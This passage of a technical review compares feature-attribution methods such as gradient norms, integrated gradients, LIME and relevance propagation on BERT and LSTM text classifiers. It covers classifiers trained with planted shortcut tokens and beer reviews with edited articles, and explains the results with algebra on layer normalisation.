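| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |
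| LIME, deletion | 0.63 (13) | 0.65 (4) | 0.78 (96) | 0.74 (27) | 0.59 (78) | 0.58 (28) |

The gradient norm finds word pairs almost as well as single markers. Its weakest result is 0.87 on IMDB, and even there its errors are near misses. If it found at least one token in every review, it missed the other in 26 per cent of them. The mean rank still rounds to 2, so the missed token must usually have been in third or fourth place.

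LIME comes second, but it is not as close to the gradient norm as it was on single markers. Its precision also depends on how it removes tokens. On SST2 with the context shortcut, precision is 0.88 when LIME replaces them with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when it deletes them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handles the unknown-word token better because that token occurs during training on the task, while the mask token does not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three versions score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.78 on IMDB with the same shortcut.

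The performance of integrated gradients drops most on IMDB, where they had found 99 per cent of single markers with the mask baseline. The baseline still matters. With the padding token as the baseline, precision on ordered pairs drops to 0.14 on SST2 and 0.18 on Toxicity.

### Results on the LSTM

| Method | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
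|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
| Gradient times input | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) | 0.68 (16) | 0.88 (5) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.72 (11) | 0.83 (6) | 0.67 (118) | 0.80 (97) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.87 (6) | 0.71 (12) | 0.71 (112) | 0.79 (94) | 0.71 (29) | 0.78 (20) |
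| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| LIME, deletion | 0.72 (7) | 0.77 (8) | 0.73 (76) | 0.77 (50) | 0.96 (2) | 0.70 (33) |
| Random | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) | 0.07 (36) | 0.06 (36) |

On the LSTM, gradient times input finds every marker for one-word shortcuts, but with the context shortcut its precision falls to 0.76 on SST2 and 0.35 on IMDB. That perfect result does not predict the drop. The method does better on ordered pairs, although the ordered rule looks harder to learn. The gradient norm's precision stays close to 0.5 throughout.

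No method is best overall. The best results in the six columns come from four methods, and the highest precision on IMDB with the context shortcut is only 0.73. For LSTMs, no method is as reliable as gradient norm is for BERT.

### Reading precision and rank together

A precision of 0.5 can mean that the method finds one token of the pair in every text, or both tokens in half of the texts and neither in the rest. Mean rank adds information because it depends on the token that is harder to find. A method that always puts #0 first and contoken last has a precision of 0.5 and a mean rank equal to the length of the text.

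Integrated gradients on the LSTM come close to this on IMDB. With the zero baseline, precision for the context shortcut is 0.67 and the mean rank is 118. Suppose that at least one token always reached the top two. Then both did so in 34 per cent of reviews, and in the others the average rank of the second token was

(118 − 0.34 × 2) / 0.66 ≈ 178

The random baseline implies reviews of about 240 tokens, so a randomly ranked token would come about 120th on average. The missing token ranked well below that, which suggests that its score often had the wrong sign.

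The gradient norm has lower precision than integrated gradients on the same reviews, 0.50, but a mean rank of 22. A developer who reads only the top two words would do better with integrated gradients, while one willing to read 22 words would usually do better with the gradient norm. Bastings and colleagues point out a similar case on Toxicity with ordered pairs, where the gradient norm and the gradient mean have nearly equal precision on the LSTM, 0.56 and 0.60, but mean ranks of 13 and 21.

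Some planted tokens may rank near the bottom because contoken itself pushes the score towards one label. Suppose it pushes slightly towards positive, whichever token it is paired with. In texts that #1 makes positive, contoken would then support the prediction and rank near the top. In texts that #0 makes negative, it would count against the prediction and rank near the bottom. The two labels are equally common in the synthetic texts, so precision would be about 0.75 and the mean rank on IMDB about 120. LIME on BERT (0.77 and 97) and integrated gradients on the LSTM (0.71 and 112) are fairly close to these values. Separate results for each label would be enough to check this guess.

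### What a developer would see

Tools for inspecting classifiers usually display the text with each token shaded by its score. Using BERT and the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues show one sentence in which four methods all shade both planted tokens most strongly, and another in which the methods disagree sharply.

When a method ranks one token of the pair high and the other low, the developer sees a single highlighted word and naturally concludes that it is a shortcut by itself. The natural way to test this is to insert the word into a few ordinary reviews. The predictions don't change because the other word is missing, so the developer could reasonably dismiss a correct lead as noise.

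Even a perfect ranking of the planted tokens doesn't reveal how their order decides the label. On BERT, the gradient norm highlights both #0 and #1 in positive and negative texts, with the same shading in either order. To find the rule, the developer has to compare several texts and notice which token comes first. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people would easily spot even a simple positional rule from a dozen highlighted texts, and they suggest adding up scores across many texts so that software can look for patterns.

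### The effect of text length

Most methods do worse on longer texts, where more words compete with the planted tokens for the top two places and a token the method misses can rank much lower. For LIME on BERT with the context shortcut, the mean rank rises from 7 on SST2 to 97 on IMDB. Relative to text length, the change is much smaller, from roughly 30 per cent of the way down the ranking to 40 per cent, but a person looking for a shortcut is unlikely to read 97 highlighted words.

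LIME also needs more computation for longer texts, since it estimates about 240 weights for an average IMDB review. On BERT with the ordered pair, its precision is 0.44 with 100 altered copies and 0.70 with 1,000. Using 3,000 adds only 0.01, so the remaining errors do not come from too few samples.

With BERT, LIME finds the context shortcut less often in toxicity comments (0.59) than in IMDB reviews (0.77), even though the comments are much shorter on average, so length can't be the only factor.

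### Why one score per token is not enough

An attribution method can highlight both tokens in a pair whether or not the effect of one depends on the other. The table compares three classifiers that respond differently to two tokens, A and B. It gives their scores for each combination of the tokens and the Shapley values when both are present.

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley values of A and B | Interaction |
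|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token adds 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Both tokens are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Either token is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | −2 |

The Shapley values are identical, although removing A would have a different effect in each case. The last column separates the rules by measuring how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones:

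interaction = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) describe the general problem in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. A token's score combines its effect alone with its effect in combination with its neighbours. This can be misleading for a phrase like "never fails to impress", from a sentiment example that Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) analyse in *SPEX*. Ordinary attribution methods mark "never" and "fails" as positive words, and only a score for the two together reveals the double negative.

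Attribution scores can also miss the effect of word order. A classifier that relies on the order of #0 and #1 might output −2 when #0 comes first and +2 when #1 does. In each text, the two tokens get equal credit for the predicted label, so neither their separate attribution scores nor their interaction within that text shows that swapping them would reverse the prediction.

### Methods that score interactions

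The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) distinguishes methods that score a chosen phrase from those that detect which words interact. Contextual decomposition, developed for LSTMs, only scores chosen phrases, so a developer would already have to suspect the planted pair.

Integrated Hessians, introduced in *Explaining Explanations* (2020), apply integrated gradients to their own output to measure how much one token affects another's contribution. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they showed a strong positive interaction between the words in "painfully funny". Archipelago, a method from *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), picked out word groups such as "thought provoking" in film reviews. These examples are plausible, but nobody knows whether the classifiers combined the words that way. *Feature Interaction Interpretability*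 (2020) is unusual in taking word order into account. It treats "not … good" and "good … not" as different interactions and measures how consistently a detector finds them across sentences given to a sentiment LSTM.

Jumelet and Zuidema ran the closest thing to a planted-pair test of these methods. They trained small LSTMs to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so that they could check each method against the language's rule. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, and only the interaction between those two matters. They scored each method by the relative rank it gave the correct interaction, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gives about 0.5.

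The choice of baseline often determined how well a method scored. With zero vectors, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. When the replacements for missing symbols came from valid strings, Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 and Archipelago 0.24. When they came from invalid strings, Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 and Archipelago 1.00. Two interaction measures based on Shapley values scored 1.00 in both cases. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail. That is a little too strong, since each scored 1.00 in one case, but neither did as well on a harder language of nested brackets.

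These findings did not carry over well to real text. On a RoBERTa classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical, zero vectors were among the best baselines, and the highest score was 0.76. The answer key was also weaker because it assumed that each word interacts most with the word it depends on grammatically. A low score could therefore mean that the method failed or that the classifier does not follow that assumption.

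Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) turn attribution scores into rules in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*. They built artificial medical records from real clinical sentences and labelled a record "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. On LSTMs trained on these records, gradient times input recovered more of the decisive words than the gradient norm did (50 per cent against 38 in the best case). This agrees with the LSTM results on planted pairs.

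Sushil and colleagues then scored short word sequences with gaps and fitted if-then rules to each classifier's predictions. One rule required high scores for "hyperglycemia", "infection" and "altered" and the absence of phrases such as "no infection", which is close to the rule that had set the labels. The rules matched the predictions with F1 scores of at least 98 per cent. Unlike a list of scores, such a rule shows that several words act together. The sequences skip at most two words, so a rule could express the order of a planted pair only if the tokens were close together. Rules built from single words matched the predictions about equally well, so the test gives little evidence about order.

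Computation was long a barrier to scoring interactions in full reviews. Kang and colleagues note that earlier interaction scores became impractical beyond about 20 features, whereas their method, SPEX, handles around 1,000. It runs the model on carefully designed combinations of masked tokens and writes the output as

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m records which tokens are masked, each k stands for a set of tokens, and F(k) is the strength of that set's effect. SPEX assumes that only a few of these strengths are large and uses an error-correcting code to find them without trying every set. At its standard settings, SPEX would need about 30,000 runs of the classifier for a 240-word review. A later version, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many.

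Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews by using it to predict the classifier's output on randomly masked texts. On a question-answering dataset, they compared the interactions it found with sentences that annotators had marked. The review *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only a set of words, which cannot confirm how those words combine.

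Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, split an existing token score into the part the token earns alone and the parts it owes to each other token. With only two tokens, the part of A's score that comes from B is

φ(B→A) = φ_A(A and B present) − φ_A(only A present)

For the three rules above, this gives 1 when both tokens are needed, −1 when either is enough, and 0 when each adds 1. A developer looking at #0 could therefore see that its whole score depends on contoken. The arrow shows which token influences the other's score, not which comes first in the text. Baniecki and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 3, a Google language model, with a few prompts in which people had marked the interacting words. They acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would need faithfulness tests.

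As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have run an interaction method on a text classifier with a planted pair. Bastings and colleagues left such methods out, but they released their modified datasets and trained models, so others could run the test without planting anything new. For the ordered pair, the tester would also have to swap #0 and #1 and run the classifier again, because masking tokens doesn't change the order of the remaining ones.

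## Why the best method for BERT differs from the best for LSTMs

On BERT, the gradient norm finds planted tokens almost every time, while gradient times input usually misses them. On LSTMs, gradient times input works better than the gradient norm. The table shows precision figures from Bastings and colleagues, averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method and setting | BERT | LSTM |
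|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Gradient mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, raw score, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, raw score, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, raw score, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.81 |
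| Integrated gradients, probability, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 100 copies | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 1,000 copies | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LIME, mask token, 3,000 copies | 0.78 | – |
| LIME, deletion, 3,000 copies | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm and gradient times input start from the same gradient, but only gradient times input multiplies it by the token's embedding. This step improves the ranking on one architecture and makes it much worse on the other.

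### The residual-connection hypothesis

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. With such a connection, a layer computes y = x + h(x), so its derivative is the identity plus the derivative of h. The identity term carries the gradient back through the layer unchanged. They did not test this hypothesis, for instance by training a similar network without the connections.

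The hypothesis could explain the LSTM results, because if an LSTM's gradient is noisy, the norm includes all the noise, while the dot product with the embedding removes any noise perpendicular to the embedding. However, an LSTM also updates its memory partly by addition, so its gradients have a similar route back, although the gates weaken it. Cleaner gradients on BERT should also help gradient times input, but it does far worse there, so something else in BERT probably makes this method less accurate.

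### What Ali and colleagues proved

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced gradient times input through a transformer one component at a time. This method gives each vector x in the network the score R(x) = x · ∂f/∂x. They checked whether each component conserves these scores, meaning that its input scores and its output scores have the same total. If a component doesn't conserve them, the explanation omits part of the prediction or counts it twice.

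An attention head outputs weighted averages yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where the pᵢⱼ are attention weights. A token affects the output both through its content xᵢ and through its influence on the weights. Assuming that the inputs and the matching scores q (the numbers that the head converts into weights) average to zero, Ali and colleagues proved that

Σ R(inputs) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

Conservation fails whenever the last term is nonzero. The head computes q from x, so q and x are likely to vary together, and some heads get too much or too little weight in the explanation.

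The result for layer normalisation is more severe:

Σ R(inputs) = [ε / (ε + Var(x))] × Σ R(outputs)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total score remains.

Their experiments also suggest that layer normalisation is a larger problem than the attention heads. They started from a text made entirely of unknown-word tokens, restored the real tokens in order of score, highest first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct label's probability. On SST2, a random order scored 0.664 and gradient times input scored 0.847. Correcting the attention heads raised this to 0.855, correcting layer normalisation raised it to 0.907, and correcting both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, correcting the attention heads alone made the result slightly worse.

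The planted-token results fit this explanation. Bastings and colleagues used an LSTM with an attention layer on top but, as they describe it, no layer normalisation. Gradient times input found every marker in that model.

### Normalising one token's vector

Ali and colleagues did not study how their result affects token rankings, so the argument from here on is an inference. BERT normalises each token's vector separately, across its 768 components. Leaving out ε and the trained scaling that follows, the operation is

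N(x) = (x − m) / s

where m is the mean of the components and s their standard deviation. Two changes to x have no effect on the result:

- Multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies both x − m and s by c, so N(cx) = N(x).
- Adding the same number a to every component raises m by a, so N(x + a) = N(x).

If the network normalises x before doing anything else with it, the classifier's score f cannot respond to either change. The derivative of f with respect to c, at c = 1, is x · g, where g is the gradient. The derivative with respect to a is the sum of the gradient's components. Both must therefore be zero:

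x · g = 0 and Σⱼ gⱼ = 0

Gradient times input and the gradient mean are both zero for every token, no matter how much the prediction depends on that token.

Suppose a token has the vector (1, 2, 6) and the classifier's score is the third component of the normalised vector, about 1.39. The gradient is roughly (0.044, −0.055, 0.011). Its components add up to zero, and its dot product with (1, 2, 6) is 0.044 − 0.110 + 0.066 = 0. Its norm is still 0.071, because normalisation removes the gradient along only two directions, and BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions rather than three.

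In practice, neither score is exactly zero, because both contain rounding errors and ε leaves a small remainder in gradient times input. These leftover values tend to be largest for tokens with large gradients, but their signs are almost unrelated to the label. A decisive token should therefore rank at the top or bottom, and come first about half the time.

### How well this fits the results

For the single marker on BERT, the gradient mean has a precision of 0.41 on all three datasets when used to explain the raw score, and 0.39 to 0.44 when used to explain the probability. These figures are a little below a half, as one would expect, because another token's remainder will sometimes be larger.

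The mean ranks fit too. If a single marker is equally likely to come first or last among n tokens, its average position is about n/2. With two markers and independent signs, at least one comes near the bottom with probability 3/4, so the mean rank should be about 3n/4, or 1.5 times as high. A random order would give a ratio of 1.33. The actual ratio is about 1.55 on IMDB and between 1.46 and 1.5 on Toxicity, but 1.75 on SST2.

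This alone would not show that normalisation is the cause, because the gradient mean also fails on the LSTM, and averaging hundreds of positive and negative components can produce an unreliable sign in any network. A small discrepancy in the BERT results is stronger evidence. Switching from the raw score to the probability should leave a ranking by gradient unchanged. The switch has no effect on the gradient mean's results on the LSTM, but it changes the method's precision on BERT by up to 0.04, which makes sense if the gradient-mean scores there are largely rounding error.

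Integrated gradients provide a separate check. With a zero baseline, the method shrinks all the token vectors towards zero together. If normalisation comes next, it undoes the shrinking at every step, and the classifier's score stays the same until the vectors are almost exactly zero. The gradient at αx is then g/α, so every step ranks the tokens just as gradient times input does. This leads to three predictions for BERT, and all three hold to two decimal places in all nine combinations:

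- Integrated gradients with a zero baseline have the same precision as gradient times input.
- Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes no difference.
- Explaining the probability instead of the raw score makes no difference.

The last of these is specific to that baseline and architecture. Explaining the probability lowers average precision from 0.65 to 0.43 with the mask baseline on BERT, and from 0.88 to 0.81 with a zero baseline on the LSTM.

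If this account is right, integrated gradients fail here in the situation they were designed for, where the function is flat along nearly the whole path. The entire change in the score would happen in an interval next to zero so small that even 1,000 evenly spaced steps skip it. The attributions would then add up to almost nothing, violating completeness. Anyone could check this on the released models.

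This explanation depends on where Bastings and colleagues took the gradient, but they say only that xᵢ is the token's embedding vector. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each word's embedding before the first normalisation. If they took the gradient at this sum, both results apply. If they took it at the word's embedding alone, the gradient mean is still zero, but gradient times input is not, because shrinking the word's embedding leaves the position vector at full size. If they took it after the normalisation, neither result holds exactly. The match between gradient times input and integrated gradients is easiest to explain if they used the sum.

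Across the nine combinations, the precision of gradient times input on BERT ranges from 0.29 to 0.59, which is too wide a spread over a large test set if the sign were an independent coin flip each time. The sign may instead be arbitrary but consistent, because the same markers appear in every synthetic text. If the remainder from ε has the wrong sign for a marker once, it may well have the wrong sign every time.

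By the same algebra, a vector half as long has a gradient twice as large, even though the classifier's score is unchanged. If the newly added markers had shorter vectors than ordinary words, their gradient norms would be inflated regardless of the label, so a marker could rank highly just because it is new.

The derivation doesn't apply directly to newer language models. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that GPT-2 and similar models normalise before each attention or feed-forward step instead of after it. The residual connection then carries the original vector forward, so the vector's length still matters. The Llama models also use a form of normalisation that does not subtract the mean, so the argument about the gradient mean fails for them.

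### How much the settings matter

The most important setting is how the method reduces the gradient to a single number. On BERT, average precision is 0.98 with either the L1 or L2 norm and 0.42 with the mean. On the LSTM, the choice between the two norms makes very little difference, except on Toxicity.

For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline matters almost as much. Among the raw-score versions, average precision is 0.65 with the mask token, 0.44 with zeros and 0.36 with the padding token. This order varies. On SST2, padding does best for the single marker, and zeros and the mask token tie for the context shortcut. On the LSTM, all three baselines average between 0.82 and 0.88.

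Explaining the probability usually makes integrated gradients worse. σ(f) flattens out when the classifier is confident, so most of the change in probability comes from a short stretch of the path, which dominates the average. On the LSTM, the largest drop for a single marker is from 0.99 to 0.78, on IMDB with a zero baseline. On BERT, explaining the probability with a padding baseline is the worst choice, with an average precision of 0.27.

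Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 seldom helps. With the raw score, precision changes by at most 0.02. The extra steps help only on BERT with the probability, the mask baseline and the context shortcut, raising precision from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB. A short, steep stretch of the path would explain why finer steps help there.

LIME needs more than 100 altered copies of each text. Using 1,000 instead of 100 raises its average from 0.68 to 0.82 on BERT and from 0.75 to 0.85 on the LSTM, and using 3,000 adds only about 0.01 more. The gain can be larger for individual shortcuts, such as the context shortcut on Toxicity, where precision on the LSTM rises from 0.58 to 0.84. Replacing tokens with the unknown-word token works best on BERT, while on the LSTM, replacing tokens and deleting them give the same average.

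The average precision of integrated gradients on BERT ranges from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the baseline and the output used. This range is wider than the gap between the method's best version and LIME, so readers can learn little from a report that integrated gradients succeeded or failed on BERT unless it specifies both choices.

### The 12 to 13 per cent result

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues got much worse results from a similar experiment in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). They took 30 per cent of the SST2 training reviews, added "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones, and trained BERT on the result. One of the two words ranked first in only 12.1 per cent of cases with the plain gradient and 13.5 per cent with integrated gradients.

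As Bastings and colleagues pointed out, Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the components of each gradient. They chose the mean because earlier work had found it effective and because, unlike the L2 norm, it can be positive or negative, and its sign shows whether a token counts for or against the label. On BERT, that sign may have been nearly meaningless.

An arbitrary sign could make a method miss a strong marker half the time, but not seven times in eight. The other misses may have occurred because "dragon" and "lizard" always agreed with the review's real sentiment, so the classifier could also rely on the praise or criticism around them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not report a test on reviews where the planted word contradicted the text, which would have shown how much the classifier depended on the planted word.

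If the planted word had the largest remainder in only a quarter of the reviews, and the sign of that remainder were random, the word would rank first in about 12.5 per cent of the reviews. This hypothetical case shows that a weak cue combined with a poor reduction could produce the reported figure. Ranking the same reviews by the L2 norm would separate the two causes.

In another test from the same paper, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient, but random signs could produce a similar score. Among 100 IMDB reviews that contained a numerical rating, integrated gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for the plain gradient. A rating such as "8/10" contains two numbers that count, so if each had a large score with a random sign, at least one would have a positive score 75 per cent of the time.

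### Propagation rules built for transformers

Ali and colleagues correct gradient times input with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with the classifier's score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ] Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 8 and 2 to an output of 10, they receive 80 and 20 per cent of its relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to the network's constant terms.

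Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers because they multiply activations together and normalise them. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) showed that simple propagation does not conserve relevance when two activations are multiplied. Residual connections conserve it but can produce very large scores. If a connection adds 1,000 and −999, an output relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores to prevent this, then combine them with attention gradients. Their test on text compared the scores with passages that people had marked as the reason for a label, so it measured plausibility more than faithfulness.

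Ali and colleagues use a simpler correction. They treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants when computing the gradient, then multiply by the input as usual. For the token (1, 2, 6), holding s constant changes the gradient to (−0.154, −0.154, 0.309), so gradient times input is 1.39, the token's full score, instead of zero. The change takes a few lines of code and makes the calculation slightly faster.

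AttnLRP, a later method that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, does not treat the attention weights as constants. Whenever the network multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each, so some relevance also flows to the parts of the network that compute the attention weights. This might matter for a word pair in which one token affects the label by changing how the model attends to the other.

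*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the half-and-half rule's scores depend on how a programmer writes a calculation. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the inputs 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero would reduce the product by the full 24.

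They also compared the scores from several methods on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the classifier's output falls when a single token is masked. The table shows each method's average correlation with the leave-one-out scores.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Constant attention weights (Ali and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

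The near-zero figures for integrated gradients agree with the method's poor record on planted tokens in BERT. The ranking of the other two is less certain. Leave-one-out misses redundant cues, which are common in long reviews. In a test that removes many tokens in turn, both propagation methods did much better than leave-one-out on IMDB. AttnLRP did slightly better than the other propagation method on SST and slightly worse on IMDB. You et al. did not include the gradient norm.

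Arras and colleagues compared propagation methods with two gradient-based ones on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. In their task, a language model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and a good method should attribute the choice mostly to the verb's subject. This grammatical standard is closer to a planted cue than annotators' opinions are, but it assumes that the model relies on the subject, whereas researchers who plant a shortcut use accuracy to check that the model relies on it.

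More recent work has mostly extended these methods to other models and uses:

- *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates the choice of rules. Its program had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including some that are not transformers. This shows that the method can run on them, not that its scores are faithful.
- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests a new propagation method by replacing the highest-scored tokens with zero vectors, or all the others, and measuring the change in the probability of the correct next token.
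- *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to language models' mistakes, explaining why a model preferred a wrong token to a particular alternative.
- Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply integrated gradients inside BERT's layers. They check whether scores for a layer's parts combine into the score for the whole layer, and find that the baseline for the attention part matters most.

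None of these tests used a planted shortcut. Treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants may make gradient times input work on BERT, and the algebra gives good reason to expect an improvement, but a better score on a deletion test does not guarantee that a planted marker will rank first. This would be easy to test on the classifiers that Bastings and colleagues released. If gradient times input recovered the markers once the standard deviation was held constant, that would be the most direct evidence that layer normalisation caused the reversal.

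## Articles planted in beer reviews: attention weights and extracted rationales

The marker-word experiments did not rank tokens by attention weight, although their LSTM had an attention layer. Zhou and colleagues tested attention in 2021, in work published at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2022. Their planted shortcut was the choice between "a" and "the" in beer reviews. They also tested rationale models, which select some words of a text and classify the text using those words alone.

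### Random labels

Zhou and colleagues first gave each review a new label at random, then edited its articles to match that label. Praise for a beer's aroma was therefore as common under one label as under the other, and only the articles could predict the label.

For images they used a more general version of this label reassignment, in which each example keeps its original label with probability r. Suppose a classifier never uses the planted cue and its predictions match the original labels in a fraction a of cases. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is

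ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

This is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r). For the beer reviews, r is 0.5, so the limit is 50 per cent. The attention classifier scored over 97 per cent on 1,000 test reviews. On that many reviews, a classifier that guessed would typically score within two percentage points of 50 per cent.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues added the cues "dragon" and "lizard" to correctly labelled texts, which gives no such guarantee. Bastings and colleagues randomised the labels of their synthetic texts, but their classifiers also had an ordinary task to learn. The beer classifier has no second task, so it is clearer which features an attribution method should identify, but the classifier is less like one that anybody would deploy.

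When r is above 0.5, a classifier can profit from both the cue and the original content. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to work out how much of the credit the cue must still receive. For a classifier with accuracy p, its share is at least

(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a classifier with perfect accuracy, this limit is 1.5 − r, which is 100 per cent at r = 0.5, 70 per cent at 0.8 and 50 per cent at 1. They trained 120 image classifiers to test whether attribution methods stayed within the limit. SHAP's scores for a planted watermark fell as r rose, as they should. The gradient's scores followed the predicted range only on photographs that contained the watermark. Neither method showed the trend for other kinds of edit, such as changes in brightness or hue.

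### When the evidence is something missing

Zhou and colleagues measured success by attribution share, the part of the total absolute score that falls on the planted features F:

share(F) = Σ_{i ∈ F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

In the image tests, usually only one of the two classes was edited. A classifier trained on such data can label a photograph negative because it has no watermark. The area where the watermark would have been should then get most of the attribution. The methods did better when the watermark or other edit was present than when it was absent. LIME has this problem because it covers parts of an image, which can hide a watermark but can hardly create one. A developer who looks at the explanation of a negative prediction may therefore be misled about its cause.

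The problem is probably worse in text, because a missing word has no token to receive a score. The article experiment largely avoids this by giving each class its own article. A classifier could still learn to predict "positive" when "the" is present and "negative" otherwise, in which case no token in a negative review would deserve the attribution. But articles should still receive nearly all the attribution in positive reviews, so their average share over both classes should be about 50 per cent or more.

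### Attention on the articles

Zhou and colleagues used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a beer-review website, with 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative reviews. "The aroma has a hint of citrus" becomes "the aroma has the hint of citrus" in a positive review and "a aroma has a hint of citrus" in a negative one.

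The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which produces a vector hᵢ, called a hidden state, at each word. An attention layer turns the states into weights aᵢ that add up to 1, and a final layer computes the label from the weighted average Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ. Attention weights are never negative, so the attribution share of the articles is the sum of their weights. This share should have been close to 100 per cent, but it was 8.6 per cent, and articles make up 7.9 per cent of the words.

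The repetition of articles within a review does not explain this result. They are all the same word, so the classifier needs only one of them, but attention concentrated on that one would still count as attention on articles.

In a harder version, only half of each review contains informative articles. Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint and matched the articles in one half to the label. They picked "a" or "the" at random and used it for every article in the other half. Attention should fall on the informative articles and not on the others.

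The first classifier they trained with informative articles in the first half did almost exactly that. With the informative articles in the second half, the weights again showed no clear pattern. They then trained ten more classifiers on each dataset. All the classifiers exceeded 97 per cent accuracy. For each kind of word, the table shows its percentage of the text, its average percentage of the attention over the 11 runs, and the standard deviation across runs.

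| Where the informative articles are | Kind of word | Percentage of words | Percentage of attention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | Informative articles | 7.9 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Whole review | Other words | 92.1 | 89.7 | 2.4 |
| First half | Informative articles | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.7 |
| First half | Uninformative articles | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| First half | Other words | 92.1 | 78.2 | 24.7 |
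| Second half | Informative articles | 3.8 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Second half | Uninformative articles | 4.1 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| Second half | Other words | 92.1 | 75.4 | 16.7 |

A standard deviation of 25.7 around a mean of 15.9 suggests one extreme run. One classifier with about 95 per cent of its attention on the informative articles and ten with about 8 per cent would give almost exactly these figures. The first classifier was probably the exception, and anyone who trained only that one would have concluded that attention works.

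When the informative articles were in the second half, both the useful and the useless articles received about three times as much attention as their frequency would predict. A developer could not tell them apart by reading the weights.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test an attribution method before relying on it, by training a classifier that must use a known cue and checking that the method finds it. Yilun Zhou told MIT News in January 2022 that anyone who uses these methods to justify a model should first check that the methods work. The attention results suggest that one such test is not enough.

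### Information moves before attention is applied

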